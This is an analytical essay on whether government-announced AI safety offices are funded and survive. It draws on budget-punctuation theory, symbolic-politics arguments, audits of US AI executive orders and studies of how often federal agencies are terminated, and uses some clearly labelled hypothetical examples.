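In England, Peter John studied spending on urban programs and found that combinations of media coverage and events, such as riots, explained major budget changes better than changes of governing party. In *Does performance change budgets?*, Lu, Hines and Willoughby (2025) studied Florida's Department of Juvenile Justice over 20 years, using a random sample of 400 newspaper articles from 1999 to 2007 to see how the press described it. They concluded that information about the department's performance built up over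 time, produced a jump in how the state funded it, and led to a new stable pattern. This supports the theory's account of slow accumulation, but a study of one department cannot show how often bad publicity has no effect on a budget.

A comparison group would help with this problem. *Disaster Experience and Budget Allocation* (2026) uses one to test whether Florida counties with more disaster damage shifted their budgets further than counties with less. The crime example has no comparison group, since there was only one federal government and it experienced the whole rise in attention.

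The strength of the effect depends on what researchers count as a response. Jones, Heather Larsen-Price and John Wilkerson compared the public's priorities in Gallup polls with several kinds of government activity. The two matched more closely where friction was low. Hearings are easy to hold, so a rise in public concern should show up there more reliably than in the budget, which has to pass through every stage from the president's request to the final law.

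The budget calendar adds a delay, about 19 months for an idea that just misses a president's budget request. By the time the money is available, public interest may have faded, as in the "issue-attention cycle" that Anthony Downs described in 1972.

Attention can hurt a program as well as help it. It brought crime programs more money but helped end the old welfare program. A wave of hearings about an AI office might therefore make a large increase more likely if the hearings are about AI accidents, or a large cut more likely if they are about the office's own failures.

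### Objections to the theory

The theory's most obvious weakness is that it describes a pattern but cannot predict when the jumps will happen. Baumgartner and colleagues, who support the theory, admit that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Jones and Baumgartner compare budgets to hurricanes. Meteorologists know how a storm grows from a patch of warm ocean, but they cannot tell long in advance which patch will produce one.

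This reply is reasonable, since knowing how often hurricanes occur is useful to insurers, but it leaves the explanation of individual jumps open to hindsight. After a budget doubles, a researcher can nearly always find an earlier rise in attention, and may never look at the issues that received just as much attention but no money. Jones and Baumgartner recognize this problem. They found that the explanation that fits education does not fit crime, and that each new case tempts researchers to adopt a different theory, so they prefer to study all the changes together.

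Another objection is that small programs can show huge percentage changes when little money is involved. A budget line that grows from $2 million to $6 million has risen by 200%, but the government has spent only $4 million more. If most of the huge percentage changes came from tiny programs, we could learn little about politics from the long tails.

Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, leave out changes from a base below $100 million in 2009 dollars, which they describe as standard practice, and the long tails remain among the larger programs. Baumgartner and colleagues report that the tails also remain when researchers measure changes in dollars or logarithms instead of percentages.

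Data with a $100 million minimum is a problem for anyone forecasting a small AI body, because an office with $10 million would not appear in it. Anderson and Harbridge's subaccounts are better evidence for an office of that size, and 23.6% of their yearly changes exceeded 50%. Large percentage changes matter even in small budgets, since a rise from $2 million to $6 million could triple an office's staff. A department can also find a small sum more easily when a minister wants quick action, and take it away more easily.

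A third objection is that the results depend on how governments and researchers sort spending into categories. If a government moves a $10 million office from one department to another, the records may show a 100% cut in the first department and a new program in the second, even though the office is unchanged. Peter John and Shaun Bevan, who studied British legislation, use the term "procedural punctuations" for changes that reflect procedure instead of new priorities.

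How large a budget jump appears also depends on the type of figure used. Segal and Baumgartner report that US housing assistance rose from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975. This is probably partly because budget authority records a long-term commitment in the year the government makes it. A 20-year housing contract can therefore look like an enormous one-year jump, even if the payments are steady. The results may also depend on the stage of the budget process the figure comes from. *Budget Punctuations in Czech Local Government* (2025) divides the process into stages for this reason, while most earlier studies treated it as a whole.

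Supporters can reply that the pattern appears under many ways of classifying spending. Baumgartner and colleagues found it in broad spending functions, in narrower categories and in agencies, and researchers in other countries found it using their own national categories. Reclassification is unlikely to have produced the same shape in all these cases.

Pooling yearly changes from different programs can produce long tails by itself. Suppose half of all programs have yearly changes with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the other half 30, both normally distributed with the same mean. Neither group is punctuated, yet the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 5.9, almost twice that of a normal distribution. Some of the measured punctuation could therefore come from mixing calm programs with volatile ones. The histories of single programs, such as crime and energy, show that real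 jumps happen too. Still, a forecaster should not assume that an AI office has the same risk of a large jump as the average program in the pool.

### What happens after a jump

Baumgartner and Jones expect many jumps to last. While an issue has wide attention, politicians create new agencies, rules and committees, and these remain after attention moves elsewhere. An agency's new budget becomes its base, and small yearly changes resume from that higher level.

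American spending on science followed this path. It rose rapidly in the late 1950s, fell somewhat after the moon landings and then leveled off well above where it had started. By contrast, energy spending rose sharply after the oil embargoes of the 1970s and then shrank over the years to a small fraction of its peak. Both increases began in a period of alarm, so we can't tell from alarm alone which jumps will last.

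Studies of many budgets also give a mixed picture. Flink and Robinson (2020) followed more than 1,000 Texas school districts for nearly 20 years and found that a significant number of jumps were immediately followed by a change in the opposite direction. An earlier study by Robinson and others found that a budget that has jumped recently is more likely to jump again. Breunig and Chris Koski found that in American states, the more punctuated a spending category was, the less it grew in the long run.

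Percentages can make reversals hard to recognize. If a budget rises from $10 million to $20 million and then returns to $10 million, the recorded changes are an increase of 100% and a cut of 50%. A researcher who pools yearly changes would count two large jumps, even though the budget ended where it began.

Segal and Baumgartner tried to correct this by putting the years back in order. They looked for trends in 3,699 yearly changes in US spending from 1947 to 2014. They defined a trend as four or more years of movement in the same direction, allowing a single year in the opposite direction if the next year canceled it out. Almost 65% of the changes belonged to trends.

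Segal and Baumgartner found that changes within trends were just as punctuated as other changes. They should have been less punctuated if governments were adjusting smoothly. Growth was also very concentrated, with 21% of the growing trends producing 80% of the increase. These findings count against reading the previous result as support for critics such as Benjamin Cashore and Michael Howlett, who argue that policy often changes a great deal through a series of small steps in one direction.

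A program can still grow very big without a large jump in any one year. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, grew fairly steadily from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, or about 7% a year after inflation. Its costs rise with the number of people entitled to it and the price of their care, a source of growth that an AI testing office lacks.

Whether a jump becomes a new base probably depends partly on how much of it pays for recurring costs such as salaries. A large increase can also be hard to use well. Workman and Thomas (2025), in *The other side of chaos*, studied American local governments that received large federal sums during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they point out that managing a large increase creates uncertainty for leaders, as a deep cut does. An AI office whose budget doubles might hesitate to hire permanent staff if it expects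 the money to disappear, and could then fail the staffed test in the year its budget is largest. It is too early to tell whether the UK institute's October 2026 increase will last.

### From a pattern to a probability

The theory is useful in forecasting mainly because it shows how uncertain a forecast should be. For the invented testing office, last year's $8 million is still the best single guess. But if the office resembles Anderson and Harbridge's subaccounts, its next budget has almost a one in four chance of being below $4 million or above $12 million.

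A bell curve would understate this risk. In the same data, 47.2% of changes were 10% or less, and changes of more than 50% were common. A normal distribution centered on no change, with the same share of changes within 10%, would give a change of more than 50% a probability of only about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600.

The chance of at least one large change grows over time. If each year were independent, a budget line with a 23.6% yearly risk would have a 42% chance of a large change within two years and a 74% chance within five. The real figures are probably lower, because large changes tend to cluster in the same volatile programs. For the same reason, the forecast range should be wider for an office whose budget has just jumped than for one whose budget has been stable for a decade.

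To estimate the chance of passing the sustained test, a forecaster also has to judge whether a large change would be an increase or a cut. A surge of news coverage and hearings is a reason to think a large change is more likely, but the forecaster also needs to know what the politicians involved want and whether the budget calendar lets them act before they turn to something else.

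## The view that announcing is the point

In the punctuated view, public attention builds up and can eventually change a budget. A more skeptical view is that politicians want the attention itself. A president or minister who announces an AI safety office gets the credit that day, whether or not the office ever hires anyone. If this is right, we should be surprised when a commitment does get funded.

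The political scientist Murray Edelman made the general argument in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He thought that many government acts give tangible benefits to organized groups and mostly reassurance to the wider public. Organized groups, such as an industry facing regulation, follow the details and press for what they want. The public doesn't follow the details, and it stops pressing once it feels reassured that someone is dealing with a threat. One of Edelman's examples was antitrust law, which calmed public anger at big business while big business kept growing.

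Matthew Cahn, summarizing this literature, writes that to work well, symbols need a credible messenger, a simple agenda and a public that is either supportive or anxious and unsure. AI safety fits this description fairly well, since few voters can judge whether a testing institute is any good.

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want only to be reelected, and worked out how they would behave. They would claim credit, which means persuading people that they personally made the government do something desirable. This is easy with a bridge in the member's own district but much harder with a national problem, where one member among 535 can't plausibly claim the result. On such problems members would take positions instead, because a popular speech or vote can earn support whatever happens afterwards. Mayhew therefore expected Congress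 to pass some laws with impressive aims and then show little interest in whether they worked.

A president or minister can more plausibly claim credit for an AI office, but mostly for founding it, because few people will learn who protected its budget three years later.

### Why the promise can go unfunded

An announcement costs very little, because a department can often open an office with money it already has. The larger cost comes in later budgets, when the office has to compete with other programs for money. Supporters of those programs will notice a cut, while voters who liked the announcement probably won't notice if a committee report leaves out the office's funding.

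Suppose a minister has already announced an AI testing office. By funding it, the minister would lose 4 units of political support, because other programs would lose money. By leaving it unfunded, the minister would lose 20 units, but only if people notice. The minister therefore loses less on average by not funding it whenever the chance of being noticed is below 20%. At 10%, for example, the expected loss is only 2 units. The credit for the announcement doesn't affect the decision, because the minister keeps it either way. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates two ways the decision could change. The minister might come to value the office's work, or somebody might start checking whether the office was funded.

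The issue-attention cycle helps explain why public interest may fade before the government has to pay for a commitment. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) divides the cycle into five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage people realize that a solution would cost a lot, partly because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention.

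Politicians have the most to gain from an announcement in the second stage. The American budget calendar is so slow that an office founded then might not get its first regular budget until the fourth stage.

Downs thought that only some problems follow this cycle. The most likely ones harm a minority of people, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. Companies and users benefit from the AI systems that create the risks, so AI fits the second condition well. But it fits the third badly because new models and incidents keep it in the news, so interest may fade more slowly than it did for the problems Downs had in mind.

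### Counting the first 45 tasks

If announcing is the point, we should expect governments to leave many announced tasks undone. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) first tested this for American AI policy in a white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) gives the full method and results.

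The researchers studied two executive orders, the AI Leadership Order of 2019 and the Trustworthy AI Order of 2020, and one law, the AI in Government Act of 2020. They identified 45 separate instructions in the three texts by looking for phrases such as "shall publish" and "shall review". Most of the instructions concerned AI research and the government's own use of AI, rather than safety testing. Some had a deadline, some required a definite action without one, and others were continuing duties. In October and November 2022, the researchers searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out each instruction, resolving ambiguities in the agencies' favor.

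| Source of the tasks | Done | Not done by the deadline | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 tasks | 27% | 16% | 58% |

(The paper's own table has the "done" and "not done" headings the other way round, but its text makes clear which is which.)

People usually quote this result as "fewer than 40%", from the paper's summary, but the 58% of tasks whose status is unknown matter more. If agencies had quietly done all of those tasks, the true completion rate would be 84%, and if they had done none, it would be 27%. The study therefore shows how hard it is to check whether agencies followed their instructions, not that they ignored most of them. More than half the cases remained unsettled after a research team had worked on them for weeks, so an ordinary voter has almost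 no chance of checking, which is a premise of the skeptical view.

Agencies missed all four of the act's deadlines, two of which concerned hiring. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, was supposed to send Congress a plan for a new AI job category by May 2021. By July 2022 it was supposed to create the category and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed. Agencies did complete some tasks, including a plan for AI technical standards, which NIST published in August 2019, and a report on cloud computing, which came out about 16 months late.

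Agencies neglected many required documents as well as work that needed staff. The AI Leadership Order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Lawrence and colleagues thought this requirement covered 41 agencies, of which five published plans. The Energy Department's plan counted as published although it had "None" written in every section. The Trustworthy AI Order required agencies to list their uses of AI. Among 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use AI, 23 had published no list. The Homeland Security Department published one but left out the facial recognition system that its border agency uses on travelers.

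The weakest kind of commitment is a statement of principles that imposes no duties. The White House published one in October 2022, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) examined public records from 15 federal departments and found limited evidence that the Blueprint had directly influenced the departments. They were doing related work, but much of it had begun earlier or came from binding orders.

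### The 2023 order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, looked much better on paper than the earlier orders. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements, of which 72% had deadlines, nearly all within a year. Deadlines seemed to help under the earlier orders, where agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them. But tasks with deadlines are also easier to verify, which may explain some of the difference. Short deadlines may also mean that the work had already started.

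The White House said after 90 days that agencies had completed all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) checked this claim. It counted a requirement as "implemented" only if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet. It used "in progress" for requirements that were partly complete, had unclear progress or needed continuing work. It rated 11 requirements as implemented and eight as in progress, and could not verify the other two.

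The researchers counted the launch of a pilot program to provide computing power for research as implemented, because the program had a website and public partners. They found no evidence beyond the fact sheet for one of the two unverified claims, that the Transportation Department had set up a new working group. They rated the government's "AI talent surge", a drive to hire specialists, as only in progress, because nobody outside the government knew how many people it had hired.

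Later reviews were more favorable. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of 69 requirements at 180 days. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) listed achievements reported that July, including new NIST guidance on generative AI, a report on synthetic content and access to computing for more than 80 research teams. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined, which were due by the end of March 2024. Nine months earlier, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that agencies had not met all their existing AI requirements and still had no government-wide guidance on buying and using AI.

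It would be a mistake to read these results as a steady rise from 27% to 100%, because each review counted different things:

| Review | Tasks counted | Confirmed as done |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, November 2022 | All 45 in two orders and one act | 27% |
| Stanford HAI, 90 days | 21 that were due and that the White House called complete | 52% |
| Stanford HAI, 180 days | 69 that were due and that the White House called complete | 71% |
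| GAO, September 2024 | 13 with clear expectations, due by March 2024 | 100% |

The Stanford reviews of the 2023 order measured how many of the government's claims outsiders could confirm. GAO chose requirements with clear expectations, which are probably easier to audit and to meet. The requirements ranged from issuing guidance to setting up working groups, according to FedScoop, a federal technology news site. An agency can do either with its existing staff.

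### Plans without budgets

The most useful evidence on money comes from Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They studied what agencies did after OMB issued detailed instructions in March 2024 under the 2023 order. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer and publish a plan for following the instructions. The researchers checked 266 agencies and sub-agencies, using public information up to October 20, 2024, and read the fiscal 2025 budget requests.

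Most large agencies followed the instructions. Of the 35 agencies, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer, and 30 had published either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. But 71 of the 80 officers named across the government already had another senior job, such as chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government. In interviews, some officers defended the double role as practical, especially in small agencies without enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers at larger agencies saw more benefit in having someone dedicated to the job.

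The gap between naming an officer and paying for one is clearest among the 24 largest agencies, which are covered by a 1990 law on financial management. All 24 named an officer and published a plan, but only 15 requested money for the position. Of all 266 agencies, 60 gave AI its own line in their budget requests, and 20 asked for staff to support the officer. Outside the Defense Department, the average request for the officer's operations was $270,000. That would pay for about one employee at the invented testing office's cost of $250,000 per person. The Commerce Department, which houses the US center, described AI governance in its plan as "broadly unfunded".

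The plans are less detailed about how agencies will carry them out. Of the 42 agencies that published full plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 explained how that body would achieve its aims. Twenty-five reported internal guidance on generative AI, and nine explained how they carried out their safeguards. Wang and colleagues warn of "compliance theater", in which following the rules replaces leadership.

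These figures fit the skeptical view well, but the budget calendar could also explain the small requests more innocently. Agencies sent their fiscal 2025 proposals to OMB around September 2023, before Biden signed the order. They could still revise them during the winter, but the detailed instructions did not exist until March 2024. Agencies may also have paid for AI work from general technology budgets. Fiscal 2026 would have been a fairer test, but President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

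### Where the record stands

Stanford HAI, which kept the most detailed record, last updated the status of the 150 requirements in June 2024 and stopped maintaining the list after Trump rescinded the order, so there is no final tally. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, published in November 2026, still cites the 2022 finding of fewer than 40%. It also cites a count of 407 federal funding opportunities related to AI, of which only nine contained explicit AI guardrails, and points out that most such studies look at a single kind of output or stage of implementation.

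This evidence is nearly all American. International pledges are harder to score because they contain fewer specific tasks. For example, the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at the Bletchley Park AI summit in 2023 set no budget or staffing targets. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto regularly scores selected promises by the G7 governments, giving −1 for no compliance, 0 for partial compliance and +1 for full compliance. A government could earn a good score for a promise to "advance" AI safety without funding a new body.

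All these scores have the same problem as a guide to follow-through. A task force can count as implemented on the day an agency creates it, even if it has no budget of its own and all its staff have other jobs. The percentages above therefore shouldn't be used as the chance that an announced AI body will pass the funded, sustained or staffed tests.

### Unwilling or unable?

An agency may miss a deadline because its leaders never cared about the task or because it lacks the people to do it. Lawrence and colleagues favor the second explanation. They point to a shortage of technical expertise and committed leadership, and to vague orders that did not make clear which agencies they covered. They also allow for other explanations, such as agencies putting less effort into an order they expect the next president to drop. Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order in December 2020, after losing the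 election.

The two explanations overlap, because a president who gives agencies new duties without seeking money for the work has chosen to leave them understaffed. Still, they lead to different forecasts. If the trouble is capacity, a funded office should do much better than an unfunded one, but if nobody cares, the money probably won't come or won't last.

Events after December 2022 suggest that outside scrutiny matters. At least eight agencies published a list of AI uses, or a statement about them, after the Stanford white paper appeared. Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates. The 2023 order had clearer tasks and deadlines, and the White House began publishing its progress. The share of agencies publishing a required AI plan rose from 12% under the 2019 order to 86% under the 2024 instructions, although the second figure covers only large agencies. The minister's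 calculation predicts these changes when the chance of being noticed goes up. But outside pressure improved what outsiders could easily see, such as published plans, and unfilled posts are much harder to see.

### When a symbolic start lasts

Even if an official founds an office only for the credit, it has a director, a few employees and some outside groups that deal with it, and all of them have a reason to defend it. Downs, like Baumgartner and Jones, expected such bodies to outlast public attention. He wrote that they "almost always persist", and gave the Office of Economic Opportunity as an example. President Johnson's administration set it up in 1964 to fight poverty, and it still existed in 1972.

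President Nixon tried to dismantle the office in 1973, Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975, and that agency closed in 1981. Some of its programs survived in other departments, including Head Start, which provides preschool education for poor children. Whether this counts as persistence depends on whether one tracks the office or its programs.

Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea on a much larger scale. They recorded 2,071 changes in the structure of the US government between 1933 and 1982, and sorted them into new organizations, replacements of old ones and abolitions without a replacement. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. Of the 12 areas with polling data, seven peaked in the decade of greatest public concern and four in the decade after. Where they could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66%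 higher afterwards than before, as Downs would have expected.

This measure is flawed because it counts abolishing an office as activity, just like founding one. Peters and Hogwood's last "decade" also ran from 1970 to mid-1982, which makes the later period look busier. The mix of changes is more informative. Their tables add up to 786 new organizations, 973 replacements and 312 abolitions, so when the government ended an organization, it was about three times as likely to replace it as to leave nothing behind. This makes an AI body more likely to be renamed or merged than closed outright. However, Peters and Hogwood did not count money or staff, so a replacement could be much larger or smaller than the original.

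Agencies' lists of their AI uses are a more recent example of a commitment that started weakly but lasted. In late 2022, about half the agencies known to use AI had ignored the requirement to produce them. Congress wrote the requirement into law that year, and OMB later standardized how agencies report. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces the requirement from Trump's 2020 order through the administrations that followed. Digital Government Hub (2026), summarizing that study, reports that listed uses rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 across 41 agencies. Some of the rise must come from agencies using more AI, but the lists continued through two changes of president. OMB's replacement instructions of April 2025 also kept the role of chief AI officer. Both cost little to maintain, though, while a testing institute that needs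 specialists and computing power has to win a much larger sum every year.

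## The view that legal design and organized support decide

A testing institute needs its funding renewed every year, even after the minister who announced it has left office. According to the fourth view, it will keep getting funded if the law makes it hard to close and organized supporters are ready to defend it. A body that rests only on an executive order is easier to close, because the next president can end it by signing another order.

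### Why agencies get the legal form they have

The political scientist Terry Moe made the argument about law in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. In his account, interest groups that press for a new agency know that their opponents may win a later election and take control of it, so they ask Congress to protect it in advance. Wikisum's *Moe*, an online summary of the chapter, lists several protections, including a detailed law that leaves little to discretion, a professional staff who will resist interference, and few political appointees.

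The opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions. They ask for procedures that let them appeal and delay the agency's decisions, and for ways for politicians to intervene. Presidents then add their own controls. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". One of his examples was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety regulator. Labor unions were worried about future governments, so they obtained rules to force the agency to act. Business obtained a fragmented structure that made acting harder.

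Protecting an office from closure can therefore be expensive. Suppose Congress is debating the hypothetical testing office, and safety groups want a director with a six-year term and a legal duty to test every large model. AI companies agree, but only if they can challenge each test result in court. The office would be hard to close, but it might spend much of its $8 million on lawyers.

In the United States, a law can help protect an agency from a new majority that wants to close it, because repeal has to pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature. The friction that delays an agency's founding therefore also delays its closure. A new British government with a majority can change the law much more easily. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, cites an argument by Moe and Michael Caldwell that politicians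 in two-party parliamentary systems instead protect their policies by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and organizing the people who receive them. If so, allies should matter more to the UK institute than legal form does. The line of statistical research on closures that Greasley and Hanretty (2016) review uses American data, so it can't settle the point.

### Reputation and allies

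Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines how agencies win allies, using the history of the Post Office and the Agriculture and Interior departments from 1862 to 1928. Officials in the Post Office and the Agriculture Department persuaded politicians to give them new programs and considerable freedom in running them. They had a reputation for doing things nobody else in government could do, and their supporters came from many separate groups. The Post Office, for example, was backed by farmers who wanted home mail delivery and by moral reformers who wanted obscene material kept out of the mail. Politicians could not easily dismiss such a mixed coalition as one special interest. Officials at Interior built no comparable coalition and won much less freedom.

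By this reasoning, an AI testing office supported only by AI safety groups is in a weak position. It would be safer if the military relied on its tests, companies used its standards, and members of both parties had constituents who worked with it.

*Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* applies a similar idea to four agencies that Congress tried to end: the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA). Only the NEA survived. The article explains this by arguing that a lively network of organizations around an agency can produce political support when Congress attacks it. Four cases are too few to test this explanation, and a researcher who already knows that an agency survived can easily find a lively network around it.

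### How often agencies end

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organizations that existed inside the executive departments in 1923 and looked for them again in 1973. Only 27 (15%) had ended. But an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears in neither year's list, so the method misses many short-lived agencies.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following every agency that the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, listed as new between 1946 and 1997. Of those 426 agencies, 251 (59%) had ended by the end of 1997. The paper incorrectly reports this share as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure.

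To compare the two results fairly, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends this year, given that it has survived so far. Here is an invented group of 100 agencies:

| Year | Agencies at the start | Agencies that end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 95 | 19 | 20% |
| 3 | 76 | 19 | 25% |

The same number of agencies end in the second and third years, but the hazard rate rises because fewer agencies are left. The chance of surviving all three years is the product of the yearly chances of survival, 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.57, which matches the 57 agencies that remain.

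Kaufman's 15% over 50 years equals a hazard rate of about 0.3% a year. Lewis's main analysis has 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency observed for one year), or 3.9% a year, more than ten times as high.

Lewis then estimated how different conditions change the hazard rate, using a Cox model, which doesn't require any assumption about how the risk changes with age:

| Condition | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of ending |
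|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half the risk |
| The president is from a different party than the founding president | 67% higher |
| One party controls the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| Control of both has passed from one party to the other | More than three times as high |
| The country is at war | About 2.5 times as high |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear effect |

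The first row is the best evidence that legal design matters, and it contradicts Kaufman, who found no difference between agencies with a statute and those without one. The party results support Moe's assumption that founders have good reason to fear the next election.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared or lost its name, its place and some of its functions together. A change of name alone did not count, so the US center's renamings would not qualify as an ending. The center might not have been in the data anyway, because Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small for the directory.

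Federal programs are closer in size to an AI safety body. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied the domestic programs that Congress established between 1971 and 2003, and distinguished programs that ended from those that were restructured. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* puts the number of programs at 2,059. Closures, restructurings and significant funding changes were all common. Congress was most likely to end, change or cut a program when its own party makeup differed a lot from that of the Congress that had created the program. Program deaths spiked, for instance, in the first year of the Reagan administration.

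This result matters more for follow-through than the agency studies do, because it covers funding as well as survival. All 2,059 programs had some basis in law, which evidently did not stop a hostile Congress from cutting them.

### The risk by age

Anthony Downs thought that an agency is in most danger just after its founding and becomes safer as it gains supporters. Theories of agency design like Moe's suggest instead that an agency is safest at the start, while the coalition that founded it is still in power.

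Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected an agency's risk of being closed to rise and then fall, because politicians need time to learn whether it works. News about an agency is rare and usually bad, and closing one is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait for some evidence of failure first. An agency that gets through its early years without a scandal earns some trust, and its risk declines.

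They tested this on 395 of the agencies in Lewis's data, of which 227 had ended. The risk did start low, rise and then fall, with a peak at about five years. Other things being equal, the odds of ending were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, and about two and a half times as high as in the ninth. But the estimated risk was just as high in the second, eighteenth and nineteenth years as in the fifth, and the difference between the first and fifth years was only just significant at the 10% level.

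For an AI body, the three budgets of the sustained test therefore fall in a period when the risk is probably rising. The bodies that governments founded in 2023 and 2024 are in that period now.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. Although politicians usually say they are closing an agency to save money, closing one costs money at first, because the government has to pay departing staff, move programs elsewhere and sometimes promise other spending to win over opponents. When Republicans wanted to abolish the Energy Department in 1996, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary cited an official study that had found an earlier proposal would save only $3.5 million. An office of 20 people would be much cheaper to close than a department, so a deficit probably protects it less.

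### Which legal forms last longest

Lewis's 2004 paper looks more closely at the features that protect an agency from the president. The model estimates how each feature multiplies an agency's expected lifetime, with the others held constant:

| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Expected lifetime, compared with agencies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 1.6 times as long |
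| Exempt from OMB's normal budget review | 9% | 4.1 times as long |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 14% | 1.5 times as long |
| Limits on appointees from one party | 5% | 3.2 times as long |

A fifth feature, exemption from the president's former power to reorganize agencies, had an even larger estimated effect, but that estimate is unreliable because only one exempt agency in the data ended.

Putting a commission in charge instead of a single administrator had the opposite effect, halving an agency's expected lifetime. Most agencies with fixed terms are commissions, so the effects have to be combined. By these estimates, a commission whose members have fixed terms lasts about 23% less time than an ordinary agency. If the law also limits how many members can come from one party, the commission lasts about two and a half times as long.

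Lewis thought that protected agencies last partly because they are hard to close and partly because Congress likes what they do. A president can pull an unprotected agency away from what Congress wants, and presidents' views change much faster than those of the typical member of Congress. Fixed terms and party limits do little to make an agency harder to close, so if agencies with these features still last longer, this suggests that Congress's approval plays a part. The evidence is thin, though, because fixed terms had the weakest statistical support of all the features and only 23 agencies had party limits. Lewis also couldn't measure agencies' policies, and had to assume that the protected ones stayed closer to what Congress wanted.

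The exemption from budget review is the feature most directly connected to money. Some exempt agencies fund themselves through fees or sales and don't need a yearly appropriation. A law that let an AI testing office charge developers for its tests would free it from part of the budget process that leaves small offices vulnerable. But the estimate of 4.1 times shouldn't be applied to such an office, because the exempt group also includes agencies of Congress and the courts.

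An agency's function also matters. In the model, a regulatory agency has a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25% for other agencies. This is encouraging for a body that enforces an AI law, but less so for one that only runs voluntary tests.

### Does the law cause the survival?

Congress may give strong legal forms to agencies that already have strong support. If so, the agencies would last because of their supporters, and the legal form would only be a sign of that support.

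Agencies with a statute can survive more often than those without one even if the statute has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies, half have strong outside support and half have weak support. Over 50 years, 80% of the strongly supported agencies survive and 40% of the others do, whatever their legal form. Congress writes a statute for 50 agencies, 40 of them strongly supported. The other 50 rest on executive orders, and only 10 of those have strong support. As a result, 36 of the 50 agencies with a statute survive, compared with 24 of the 50 without one. This gap of 24 percentage points is about the size of the one in Lewis's simulations, in which agencies with a statute are 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50 years.

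Lewis tried to address the problem by comparing agencies that did similar work, such as regulation, and by controlling for political conditions when each agency began. The results held up. But Lewis acknowledged that the ideal measure would have been each agency's support among the people it served, and no such measure existed, so the objection still has force.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, limited differences in origin by studying the 63 federal bodies founded between 1933 and 1936, during President Roosevelt's New Deal. All began during the same economic crisis, under the same president and a Democratic Congress. More than half lasted 12 years or less, and 16 still existed in 2007.

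The bodies that Congress created by law lasted 37 years on average, and the others lasted 23. After the researchers accounted for other differences, creation by law had no statistically significant effect. This is weaker evidence against Lewis than it seems, because only eight bodies were created by executive or departmental order, too few to measure the difference well. The estimates still put the yearly risk of ending roughly 30% lower for bodies created by law than for those eight.

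The effect of other features depended on the body's age. A board or commission increased the risk for about the first six and a half years and reduced it afterwards. Independence from existing agencies followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. If the same is true of AI bodies, an independent commission might be at greater risk during its first few budgets than an office inside a department.

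Supporters also closed many of these bodies. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83% of the closures happened. Some of the bodies had been set up to relieve poverty and unemployment, and lost their purpose when the crisis passed. An AI office could likewise lose its supporters if they decided that another body did the job better.

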